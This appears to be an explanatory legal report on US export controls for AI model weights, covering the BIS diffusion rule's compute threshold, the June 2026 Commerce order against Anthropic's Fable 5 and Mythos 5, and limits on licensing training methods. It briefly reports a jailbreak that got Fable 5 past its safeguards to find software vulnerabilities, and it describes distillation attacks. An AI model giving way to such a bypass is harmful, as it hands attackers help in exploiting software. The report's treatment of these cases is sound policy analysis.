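The entry's technical notes use a simple layer with N parameters to explain how to count operations. Running one piece of training data through the layer takes a multiplication and an addition for each parameter, or 2N operations. Working backwards to correct the parameters takes another 4N. Training on D pieces of data therefore takes about 6 × N × D operations. For a language model, D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words).

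Take a model with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens, the size of Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B:

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations

This is a little over a third of the threshold. A model of the same size would need about 41 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶.

The count of training operations included fine-tuning and other later training, but not the collection and preparation of data. If more than 10 per cent of a model's training operations used unpublished data generated by a single other model, BIS required the developer to add the operations that generated the data to the count. If the other model's weights were unpublished, the developer also had to add the operations used to train it.

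Suppose a company trains a closed model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and uses it to generate most of the training data for a smaller model, which takes 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train. The smaller model counts as having used at least 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations, so the entry covers it, although neither training run reached the threshold. Without this counting rule, a company could have transferred much of a large model's ability to a small one and exported the small one freely.

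The same rule probably applied to agents trained by reinforcement learning, because BIS treated different versions of a model as a single data-generating model. If training on an agent's attempts made up more than 10 per cent of the total, the computation used to produce those attempts would probably have counted too. The 6 × N × D estimate omits this computation, so it could be far too low for an agent that made many attempts.

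### Who needed a licence?

The licence requirement applied to exports to every country, but License Exception AIA removed it for companies based in the United States or in 18 partner countries and territories, including Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. These companies could receive weights without a licence at a facility anywhere except Macau and countries under a United States arms embargo, such as China.

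Eligibility depended on where a company and its ultimate parent were based. An American company could use the exception for its own data centre in India, but the London subsidiary of an Indian company could not use it at all.

The facility also had to meet security conditions, according to the regulatory text reproduced in *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), from AGORA's online archive of AI policy documents. The operator had to store the weights on devices that held no other organisation's data, limit how fast information could leave through any interface that gave access to the weights, and vet everyone with unescorted access to the data centre. Companies had until January 2026 to comply.

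Under the regulation, BIS would apply a presumption of denial only to applications for recipients based outside the listed places. The preamble is inconsistent, applying that presumption to every application for weights in one passage and a presumption of approval to the listed places in another. BIS justified the presumption of denial by arguing that a mistake would be hard to undo, because a terrorist group that obtained the weights once could permanently keep the model's full capabilities and copy them for others.

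The rule did not restrict access to a model that stays on its developer's servers. The table shows how the rule would have treated several transactions by an American developer with a closed model above the threshold. Poland, although a NATO ally, was not on the list.

| Transaction | Treatment under the rule |
|---|---|
| Copying the weights to the developer's own data centre in Poland | No licence application if the facility met the security conditions |
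| Sending the weights to a Japanese company in Japan | No licence application if the facility met the security conditions |
| Sending the weights to a Polish company | Licence required, with a presumption of denial |
| Letting a Polish company send prompts to the model | No new restriction |
| Posting the weights on a public website | No licence required |

### Weights made abroad

A new foreign direct product rule extended the EAR to some weights produced outside the United States. It covered a closed model above the threshold if it was trained at a facility abroad with specified advanced chips or computers that were subject to the EAR. BIS said many foreign developers were building their most advanced models with chips made directly with American technology.

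For example, a French company that trained such a model in Paris on these chips would have had to follow the EAR when it sent the weights to Brazil. It might have been able to use License Exception AIA, because France was on the list. Later fine-tuning on other chips would not have taken the model outside the EAR. But the rule did not cover weights that a foreign company trained entirely on chips not subject to the EAR, so its effect depended on how many developers relied on American technology.

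BIS also warned American cloud providers that if they trained a model for the American subsidiary of a company based outside the listed places, the subsidiary might send the finished weights to its parent without a licence. BIS expected the provider to ask whether the customer planned to export the weights and, if so, either apply for a licence or tell the customer to apply.

### Deemed exports

The rule let companies based in the United States or another listed place give their foreign "permanent regular employees" access to covered weights without a deemed export licence. A Chinese engineer with a permanent job at a Californian laboratory, for example, would not have needed a licence under the new worldwide requirement.

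The preamble described the exemption as covering persons employed by these companies, but the regulation limited it to permanent regular employees, so a summer intern or a visiting student would probably not have qualified. The exemption also applied only to the worldwide requirement, which BIS based on regional stability. Separate anti-terrorism controls on the weights covered Iran, Syria and North Korea, so a company might still have needed a licence for an Iranian employee.

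BIS would have had little reason to write this exemption unless it thought giving an employee weights could be a deemed export. The exemption is some evidence on that disputed question, though it does not settle whether an employee who can run a model but not copy it has received the weights. It also shows that BIS can control weights without shutting out most foreign staff, the main harm Rozenshtein expects from such a control.

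### Why published weights stayed free

Entry 4E091 did not cover weights that were "published" in the ordinary sense of section 734.7, however much computation the developer had used to train them. A developer needed a licence to send a covered model privately to a Polish company, but not to post the same file publicly, where that company could download it.

BIS gave several reasons for not controlling open-weight models. It knew of none trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it judged the best of them less powerful than the best closed models. Open weights let small research groups study safety and develop defences against cyberattacks, and they let small companies build specialised products, such as translation software. Governments and independent researchers could also examine the models for risks. With a closed model, only the developer, partners that had negotiated access and anyone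 who had stolen the weights could do work that required the weights.

BIS was judging the models of January 2025. It said the benefits of open-weight models outweighed the risks "for now", and that the government would keep monitoring them in case it needed to act. The rule is therefore weak evidence that BIS considers all open weights safe. It does show that BIS applied the general exclusion for published information to weights, even though it described a single theft of closed weights as an extreme risk.

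### A threshold that could rise

BIS also excluded some closed models, reasoning that once a powerful open-weight model is available, nobody has a reason to steal a weaker closed one.

To apply this exclusion, an exporter first had to identify the most advanced published model, as measured by an aggregate of widely used benchmarks. The exporter then had to work out how many operations it would take to train an equally capable model using the most efficient published methods. The entry did not cover closed models trained with fewer operations than that. Exporters could rely on any guidance from BIS or any technical opinion from the U.S. AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, or ask BIS to classify the model.

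In January 2025 this exclusion made no practical difference, because the best open models had been trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. If a developer had then published a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, the threshold for closed models would have doubled, provided that the new model was the most advanced published model and no published method could match it with less computation.

| Model | Before publication | After publication |
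|---|---|---|
| Closed, 0.8 × 10²⁶ operations | Outside 4E091 | Outside 4E091 |
| Closed, 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations | Covered | Outside 4E091 |
| Closed, 3 × 10²⁶ operations | Covered | Covered |
| The newly published model, 2 × 10²⁶ operations | Covered | Outside 4E091 |

By publishing a model's weights, one developer could therefore have freed its competitors' weaker closed models from the licence requirement. BIS accepted this because controls on those models would no longer have kept much from an adversary.

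Because the rule referred to published methods, the threshold would have stayed at 10²⁶ if such a method had made it possible to match the open model with 0.8 × 10²⁶ operations. However, BIS specified that the threshold should not fall as algorithms improved, so a more efficient method published later would not have restored controls on the freed models.

BIS said in the preamble that it would not require a licence for closed models less powerful than the best open one, but the regulation only approximated this policy by comparing the amounts of computation used in training. A closed model trained inefficiently with 3 × 10²⁶ operations could therefore have needed a licence even if it was weaker than an open model trained with 2 × 10²⁶.

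### Fine-tuned versions of open models

Many companies train an open-weight model further and do not publish the modified weights. BIS therefore had to decide how much further training a company could do before the control applied.

The regulation allowed additional training of up to 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25 per cent of "the training 'operations' defined in Note 2", whichever was higher. The preamble gives the fixed amount as 2 × 10²⁵, but the regulation is binding. The percentage is also ambiguous because two notes are numbered 2. One contains the exclusion for closed models weaker than the best open one, and the other, a technical note, defines operations in general. The percentage could therefore have been a share of the floating threshold or of the original model's own training. Both readings give the same answer if the published model itself sets the threshold, but they could differ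 otherwise.

For the model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, 25 per cent is 5 × 10²⁵, which is higher than the fixed amount. A company could have added 4 × 10²⁵ operations and exported the new weights, unpublished, without a licence under 4E091. If it had added 6 × 10²⁵, it would have needed a licence or an exception unless it published the new weights.

The limit mattered only for models above the general threshold. Training the 405-billion-parameter model with another 3 × 10²⁵ operations would have exceeded the fixed amount, but the total would have been 6.8 × 10²⁵, below that threshold, so 4E091 would not have covered the resulting model.

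### Did the rule reach training methods?

The rule did not create a licence requirement for training methods. Entry 4E091 covered only the values that a model learns, so it did not cover reward functions, training settings, environments or papers. The general technology entry, 4E001, did not cover methods for producing weights either, because it concerns listed equipment and software, and BIS listed weights as technology. An unpublished method for training a model above the threshold would most likely have remained EAR99.

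The rule's security conditions also covered training methods. Operators that stored covered weights under License Exception AIA, or that held BIS's special approval to receive large numbers of chips, had to give "proprietary techniques used for advanced AI training" the same high level of protection as the weights. The conditions applied only to these operators. They required them to guard secret methods against theft and tampering, but did not require a licence to share those methods. The conditions also expressly did not prevent the intentional publication of weights, data or code.

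BIS attributed the lead of closed models partly to "proprietary algorithmic advances" that let their developers get better results from the same computing power. A secret method of this kind could help a foreign company train a dangerous model while staying below 10²⁶ operations. BIS apparently considered weights and chips the more important bottlenecks, and it did not explain why it left unpublished methods uncontrolled.

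### Objections to the rule

The most common complaints concerned the rule's effects on trade and alliances. Morrison Foerster reports that industry, partners and allies protested, and Steptoe reports that the Trump administration said the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged diplomatic relations. BIS had tried to address such concerns in advance with the licence exceptions, the four-month delay before compliance and the exclusion of most models. These measures did little for companies based outside the listed places, which faced a presumption of denial for the most advanced weights. However, the complaints were about the whole rule, including worldwide licensing of chips, so they are weak evidence of what critics thought of 4E091.

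Another objection is that computation is a poor measure of danger. Two models trained with the same number of operations can differ greatly in ability, and better methods reduce the computation needed for a given ability. BIS conceded that better measures might emerge, but a count of operations is practical because a developer can estimate it before training starts, whereas testing for dangerous capabilities requires a working model.

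The exclusion for published weights is harder to defend if the aim is to keep dangerous models from adversaries. A developer could have legally made a model available to China by posting its weights online, even though BIS would probably have refused a licence to sell the same model to a company in Poland. BIS's justification depended on open models remaining less capable than closed ones. If open models caught up, BIS would have grounds to reconsider the exclusion, but it would have to decide whether the security benefit justified the loss to researchers and small companies.

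The rule's withdrawal also drew criticism. Before the rule, Chinese companies could rent computing power from American cloud providers to train models, because the chip controls did not clearly cover this service. The warning to cloud providers and 4E091 were meant to close this gap. The National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* argues that withdrawing the rule appeared to reopen it.

### The rescission

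According to *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), companies could use the new licence exceptions as soon as BIS published the rule. They did not have to follow the main restrictions until 15 May 2025. On 13 May, BIS announced that the Commerce Department had started to rescind the rule, as the law firm Akin Gump reported in *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025). BIS also said it would not enforce the rule in the meantime, and issued guidance on chips used to train AI models the same day.

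The announcement did not remove the rule from the regulations. BIS planned a formal notice and a replacement but gave no timetable and did not describe the replacement, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs*. The Federal Register's record of the rule lists 67 public comments and links to a regulatory agenda entry for the rescission.

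4E091 remained on the control list for the next 18 months, but BIS declined to enforce it. It was still on the list in June 2026, when BIS ordered Anthropic to obtain licences for two of its models. Morrison Foerster says companies were unsure during this period whether parts of the rule that repeated older BIS guidance still applied.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally rescinded the diffusion rule on 19 November 2026, in the same measure that restricted remote access to advanced chips. BIS said in that measure that it had never enforced the rule. It removed 4E091 and most of the licence exceptions, but kept an exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips.

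The November measure replaces part of the diffusion rule's policy on computing power, but not its control on weights. It requires a licence for supplying data centres that serve Chinese companies, among others, when the computing power exceeds that of about 2,500 chips at the threshold for the strictest chip controls. This addresses much of the cloud problem directly, without classifying the model that a customer trains. The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the measure, but it does not mention model weights.

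As of early December 2026, BIS has not replaced 4E091. Closed weights are still subject to the EAR, but a general-purpose model's weights are most likely EAR99, however much computation was used to train it. BIS could add a similar entry without first asking for comments, as it did when it issued the diffusion rule under the Export Control Reform Act. China adopted the same 10²⁶ threshold in its October 2026 draft.

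## What did the June 2026 order against Anthropic establish?

In June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic, an American AI company, a letter requiring it to obtain a licence before any foreign person could receive two of its closed models. The department did so even though its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was not enforcing the control-list entry for model weights at the time. Anthropic withdrew both models worldwide the same day. The department lifted the requirement 18 days later, before any court had ruled on it.

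### From the first letter to the withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. According to the text quoted in Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), Anthropic had to apply for a licence before exporting, reexporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The requirement expressly included deemed exports and applied "until further notice". Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply.

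According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered all access by foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it turned off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available. Britain's AI Security Institute, which had been testing the two models, also lost access, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

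Lutnick partly relaxed the order on 26 June. A second letter, first reported in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 without a licence to more than 100 American institutions and their foreign employees. Anthropic's own foreign employees could also use the model again. The letter left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of approved institutions at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*.

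On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, in a statement quoted in Fox Business's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic made Fable 5 available worldwide again from 1 July. Mythos 5 remained available only to selected partners.

The withdrawal came with conditions. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) lists three commitments by Anthropic: to detect and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Commerce reserved the right to consider a new licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The law firm represented a company suing over the order, so its criticism of the settlement is not neutral, but 9to5Mac reports the same three commitments.

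### The government's reasons and Anthropic's reply

In his letter, Lutnick named a risk but apparently gave no facts to support it. According to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), officials feared that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. Harvard Law Review's essay on the order notes that the letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

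Officials said elsewhere that Amazon researchers had reported a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards, that led Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities. According to Rozenshtein, David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that Anthropic had refused. Semafor reported a separate concern that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China.

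Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and the vulnerabilities minor. In its later tests, less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, identified the same vulnerabilities. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests, and reported that the classifier blocked the technique in over 99 per cent of cases. The classifier also blocked harmless coding requests more often.

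Anthropic ran these tests on its own product and had an obvious commercial interest in the result. The government has not published tests of its own. According to S&P Global (2026), BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee in July that the order rested on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. He said the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation carries out such assessments. Anthropic says researchers there tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. Officials could still have considered the remaining risk too high, but they have not said publicly what level of risk they would accept.

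### How a letter can create a control

An item not on the control list can still be subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), and part 744 of those regulations lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restrict it because of who might use it or for what purpose. Lutnick cited one of these provisions, section 744.22(b). Under the text BIS reproduces, it may inform a company individually that it needs a licence for specific exports of "any item subject to the EAR". To do so, BIS must find an unacceptable risk that the item will go to a military-intelligence use or user in certain countries.

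BIS therefore did not have to write a list entry, set a computing threshold or ask for public comments. Kessler told the committee that BIS does not necessarily put is-informed letters through the interagency process in which the State, Defense and Energy Departments review licence applications. An individual letter also binds only the company that receives it, so other developers could continue selling similar models.

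Section 744.22 is one of the controls that BIS introduced in *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls and Controls on Specific Activities* (2021). The section names Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, along with the countries under the heaviest restrictions, such as Iran and North Korea. A "military-intelligence end user" is an intelligence or reconnaissance organisation of the armed services, or a national guard.

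A "military-intelligence end use" is narrower than it sounds, covering work such as developing, operating or repairing weapons and other listed military items to support one of those organisations. A Russian military intelligence officer's use of Fable 5 to look for flaws in a foreign bank's network might not qualify. But the officer's organisation would be a military-intelligence end user, and BIS can act on the risk that an item will reach such a user.

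The order's worldwide scope is harder to justify. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the finding of risk a factual basis, but it knows of no precedent for using this provision against every foreign person, regardless of country or purpose. The provision's text gives BIS some support, because diversion can happen through an intermediary anywhere. For example, a shell company in Lisbon could buy access and pass it to a Chinese agency. But the provision refers to "specific" exports, and an order that covers every foreign customer and employee is not specific in any ordinary sense. BIS also reviews applications under this section with a presumption of denial, so a Canadian accountant who wanted to use Fable 5 would probably have been refused a licence.

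Lutnick's other authority was a section of the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) on emerging technologies. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power. The section, in the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* title, allows interim controls "such as by informing a person that a license is required for export". This closely describes an is-informed letter.

But those controls apply only to technology that the government has identified through an interagency process, which must include a public comment period. Akin Gump's *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* (2018) also read the new law as requiring an interagency process under regular order. The letter came only three days after the models were released, which is too soon for a comment period on them to have taken place. Commerce could argue that it had already identified some broader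 class of AI technology, but the published accounts of the letter mention no such finding. Kessler's point about interagency review therefore fits section 744.22, which has no such step, better than it fits this statute.

The same section of ECRA forbids Commerce to use its emerging-technology power to control technology described in section 1702(b), part of an older emergency-powers law. One paragraph of that provision, known as the Berman Amendment, protects "informational materials". That protection therefore limits controls based on the emerging-technology power, although the Harvard essay treats it as a limit that the EAR lack. Whether a model or its answers are informational materials remains unsettled.

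### Is a prompt an export?

Both authorities concern exports, reexports and transfers. A letter can add a licence requirement to an export, but it cannot make another activity an export. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes the order as stretching laws on technology transfers to cover the mere use of a model. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) points out that when a customer abroad uses a hosted model, the answer crosses the border but the weights stay on the developer's servers.

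The operative sentence of the first letter requires a licence to export "the Mythos or Fable models" and does not mention prompts. On a narrow reading, it stopped Anthropic from sending the weights abroad or giving them to foreign staff, and did not affect customers. Anthropic chose the broader reading, which did affect customers, and this was prudent for a company facing criminal penalties. The letter of 26 June suggests that Lutnick meant the broader reading too. He wrote that trusted partners could now "access" Mythos 5, and allowed this by lifting the licence requirement for exporting the model to them.

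The ordinary rules distinguish several things that Anthropic might do:

| Action | Is it an export? |
|---|---|
| Sending the weights to a company in Toronto | Yes |
| Giving a Canadian employee in San Francisco a copy of the weights | Probably, as a deemed export |
| Answering an ordinary prompt from a customer in Toronto | No, if BIS's past advice on cloud services applies |
| Answering an ordinary prompt from a Canadian in San Francisco | Probably not, because the answer does not reveal the model's technology |
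| Sending either person unpublished instructions for writing intrusion software | Possibly, as an export of the instructions |

The advice on cloud services is the best evidence against the government's position. Mayer Brown cites three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which remote access to cloud software is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. The opinions were still on BIS's website at the end of June 2026, and companies had widely relied on them. BIS could change its advice. Unlike an online spreadsheet, a language model can generate new technical information, which may affect how the rules treat its answers, but this does not mean that the customer has received the model itself.

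The Harvard essay also compares hosted access with object code, which the deemed export rule excludes even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from it. Someone who prompts Fable 5 receives even less, since they get no copy of the program. This comparison helps Anthropic only with foreign persons inside the United States, because sending object code abroad is an ordinary export. For a customer in Toronto, Anthropic would have to rely on the fact that the model never left its servers.

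#### Distillation

The Harvard essay predicts that the government will argue that access is equivalent to release because of distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. The risk is real, and Anthropic itself has often warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek have extracted its models' capabilities this way.

Most customers, however, never attempt distillation. BIS does not count potential access as a release, and a person who asks for help with a tax form has not distilled the model. Even successful distillation produces new weights that imitate the original model's behaviour. The government might do better to argue that a large collection of answers is itself information necessary to develop a model. That theory could justify restricting customers who send suspicious numbers of questions, but not excluding every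 foreigner.

#### Answers as technology

Rozenshtein suggests that a model's answer may itself be technology if it contains information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, such as software for cyberattacks. The user plainly receives the answer, so the government would not have to show that the user received the model to establish a release.

This theory is plausible for some answers. Unpublished instructions for writing intrusion software could fall under entry 4E001 on the control list, but most of what a model writes would not. A translated menu, for example, is not necessary for any controlled item, and an answer that only repeats published information is outside the EAR. Even some answers about software flaws would not be controlled, because the relevant technology entries do not apply to vulnerability disclosure.

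The letter did not take this approach either. According to the Harvard essay, the letter named two models but specified no category of answers and no controlled items that the answers would help to develop. Answers that the model has not yet written are at most potential technology. Commerce could reply that nobody can review every answer in advance, so it must block them all if the safeguards are inadequate. Rozenshtein considers this the justification that a blanket ban would need. It depends on how well Fable 5's safeguards worked, which Anthropic and the government disagreed about.

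#### Was Fable 5 already published?

According to the Harvard essay, Anthropic had a "plausible out" because section 734.7 excludes software that has been widely disseminated. But that section also requires that people be free to pass the software on. Anthropic said that hundreds of millions of people had access to the model, but customers could not download the weights or share a copy. Mythos 5 was not open to the public even as a service.

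The argument works better for individual answers. If a customer posts an answer on an open website, the information in it may become published, but the model that wrote it is still unpublished.

### The lawsuit and the questions from Congress

The main court challenge came from Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer in San Jose, California, that makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers. The company relies on Anthropic's models, and some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada. On 23 June it sued the government in federal court in Washington, asking the court to cancel the order (*Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States*).

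MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Legion argued the order exceeded the government's powers under ECRA and the emergency-powers law, and violated the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions. Legion also argued that the model and its answers were protected informational materials. Anthropic was not a party. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* reports that Legion dropped the case after access returned. The court therefore never decided whether a prompt is an export.

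Four members of the House had already sent Lutnick twelve questions on 18 June, in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026), released by Rep. Liccardo's office. They asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process for emerging technologies, what evidence it had of a military-intelligence risk, and whether other models had the same capability, including open-weight models that remained unrestricted. They requested answers by 26 June, but as of early December 2026 no reply appears to be public.

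An executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary process in which developers could give the government access to advanced models up to 30 days before release. Spencer Fane points out that the order expressly disclaimed any mandatory licensing. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera questioned whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward voluntarily. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the process. A developer that had seen Anthropic lose its main product for 18 days might reasonably doubt how voluntary the process was.

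Congress has also considered giving BIS clearer authority over remote access. The *Remote Access Security Act* (2026) would amend ECRA to cover a foreign person's access to a controlled item through a network connection. The access would have to pose a serious national security risk, according to BillTrack50's summary. The House passed the bill on 12 January by 369 votes to 22, according to The Lobby. It then went to the Senate Banking Committee, where it remained in August 2026, according to PolicySoup. A Senate version introduced in December 2025 went to the same committee.

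Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein treat the bill as a sign that BIS lacks this authority today. The bill is modest evidence, since only one chamber has passed it and legislators sometimes clarify a power that an agency already has. But BIS's November 2026 rule on remote access to chips also suggests that it lacks the authority, because the rule requires a licence for supplying the chips, which is an ordinary export.

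### Unpublished models and published methods

The episode showed that the Commerce Department could force an unpublished model off the market within hours, without a list entry or a court order. It demonstrated practical power more than legal authority, because Anthropic complied and the department withdrew the order before anyone obtained a ruling.

BIS would have a stronger legal case if it sent a similar letter about an unpublished training recipe. The June letter named only the two models. If it had also named the reward code and settings that Anthropic used to train them, there would have been no comparable dispute, because emailing unpublished code abroad is plainly an export. BIS would still have had to show an unacceptable risk of diversion or meet the conditions of the emerging-technology statute.

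A letter under section 744.22 cannot restrict a published method in the same way, because that section applies only to items subject to the EAR. If Anthropic had posted a paper on its training methods on 9 June, a letter three days later could have covered the weights and any unpublished settings, but not the information in the paper.

The emerging-technology statute gives BIS slightly more room, because it refers to "technology" and contains no express exclusion for published information. But it directs Commerce to establish controls under the EAR, which currently exclude published technology. BIS would first have to amend that exclusion, as it did for gun files, and the statute's bar on controlling protected informational materials would still apply.

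## Could the United States require a licence to publish training methods?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) probably has the statutory power to narrow the exclusion for published information, at least for some code and model weights, because the exclusion is in its own regulations. The First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, is a bigger obstacle and would probably make a licence requirement for ordinary research papers unconstitutional. It gives source code weaker protection, and legal scholars disagree about whether it protects weights at all.

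### What the statute allows

The definition of technology in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) resembles the one in the export regulations. As set out in the United States Code, ECRA's definition has no exclusion for published information or the results of fundamental research. Posting a file online also fits the statute's broad definition of an export. Giving the method away makes no difference, because ECRA requires the President to impose controls whatever the nature of the transaction, including a "voluntary decision" to export.

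The exclusions for publication and fundamental research come from the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Congress left them in place in 2018, when it continued the existing regulations until they were modified or revoked under the new act. This suggests that Congress accepted the exclusions but expected BIS to be able to change them, as BIS later did for gun files. Under the Arms Export Control Act, the President decides what counts as a defence article, and the exclusion for the public domain is likewise in regulations, the State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR).

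Commerce may use its authority under ECRA only to further all the objectives in the act's policy section. These include maintaining American leadership in science and limiting unilateral controls to specific national security and foreign policy interests. A company opposing a new control could argue that requiring an American licence for a method that anyone can download does not serve these objectives.

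A lawsuit on that basis would be hard to win. ECRA exempts most of Commerce's export control work from the main provisions of the Administrative Procedure Act, including those on public comment and judicial review. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals relied on this exemption when it lifted the injunction that had delayed the transfer of gun files to Commerce's control. Before it amends the EAR, BIS must notify two congressional committees and explain its reasons, but it does not need their approval.

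Courts could still question whether Congress gave BIS so much power. Mark and Scher (2025) argue in *Governing AI R&D*, a legal analysis of proposals to restrict dangerous AI, that a licensing regime for AI models would need new legislation. They rely partly on the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear authority from Congress for decisions of great economic or political significance. BIS could reply that ECRA directs it to control technology. That reply would be convincing for a narrow exception covering a few kinds of file, but less so for a rule that required thousands of researchers to get permission before posting papers.

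### The Berman Amendment

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the basis for most American sanctions, contains an exception for information called the Berman Amendment, after Representative Howard Berman. The amendment, which appears in the U.S. Code section *Presidential authorities*, bars the President from regulating or prohibiting the export of "any information or informational materials" under the Act, whatever their format and whether or not the export is commercial. Its examples include publications, films, photographs, CD-ROMs and news wire feeds. Congress passed the first version in 1988 and broadened it in 1994.

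The amendment appears to limit all controls under ECRA, not only those on emerging technologies. Section 4813(b) bars Commerce from controlling any item that the sanctions law's exceptions prevent the President from controlling. Harvard Law Review's essay on the Anthropic order does not mention this provision.

It is unclear how much the amendment protects. ECRA defines technology as information, so a literal reading of the amendment would forbid almost every control on technology, even controls on secret designs. Congress can hardly have intended this in a statute that tells Commerce to control technology.

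The Berman Amendment used to avoid this conflict by leaving out exports that the government controlled under two sections of the 1979 export act. Congress repealed both sections when it passed ECRA, but did not update the cross-reference. At least three readings are possible:

- The exception for controlled exports ended with the sections it refers to, and the amendment now protects all information.
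- The cross-reference preserves the law as it stood before the repeal, so the amendment does not protect the kinds of information that the government controlled under the old act.
- "Informational materials" covers only things like the listed examples, such as books and films, and not technical files that someone uses to make or run something.

A published research paper has a good claim to protection under all three readings, because it is a publication and the regulations under the 1979 act generally did not control technology that was already public. Source code and weights have a weaker claim under the third reading, because the government could describe them as tools. The customer that sued over the June 2026 order raised the Berman Amendment, but dropped its case before the court could interpret the amendment.

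Another exception in the same law protects personal communications that do not transfer "anything of value". An engineer who explains a secret training method to a foreign friend by phone might try to rely on this exception, but a court would probably consider the method valuable.

### Prior restraint

A prior restraint is a government order or rule that blocks speech or publication in advance. Courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional, and are more suspicious of them than of punishment afterwards, because a prior restraint can keep the public from ever seeing the material.

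In the best-known case, the Supreme Court refused in 1971 to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified Defense Department history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he could not say disclosure would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. Mark and Scher treat these words as the test the government would have to meet.

In 1979, a federal district court in Wisconsin stopped a magazine from printing an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works (*United States v. The Progressive*). Morland had worked from public sources and interviews. The government sued under the Atomic Energy Act, and the judge granted an injunction because he thought the article might help another country build the bomb sooner.

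The defence later found government reports with similar information on the open shelves of a library at Los Alamos. The judge kept the injunction because officials had released the reports by mistake. In September 1979 a newspaper, the Press Connection, printed a letter with much the same information, and the government dropped the case. Mark and Scher note that the decision therefore does not bind other courts. The case shows that a judge may block the publication of technical information that is already partly public, but that the government may stop pursuing a case once the information has spread.

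#### Safeguards for licensing

A licensing scheme can be a prior restraint even if officials approve most applications. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a state system for licensing films because it lacked safeguards against censorship. Mark and Scher list four safeguards that a licensing scheme for speech needs. The present system of export licensing seems to fall short on each of them:

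| Safeguard | Export licensing under ECRA |
|---|---|
| Clear standards for approval | Officials apply broad national security and foreign policy aims |
| A prompt decision | Congress's goal of 30 days is not binding, and the average in 2025 was 62 days |
| Judicial review | ECRA excludes review under the Administrative Procedure Act |
| The government must justify a refusal | The exporter has to apply, and BIS does not have to go to court to refuse |

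These gaps would matter far more if BIS required a licence to post a paper than they do for a machine tool, because only the paper is speech. The lack of ordinary judicial review protects BIS from claims that it misread ECRA, but makes its licensing system easier to challenge under the First Amendment. Courts require very clear wording before concluding that Congress has barred constitutional claims, so an author could probably still bring one.

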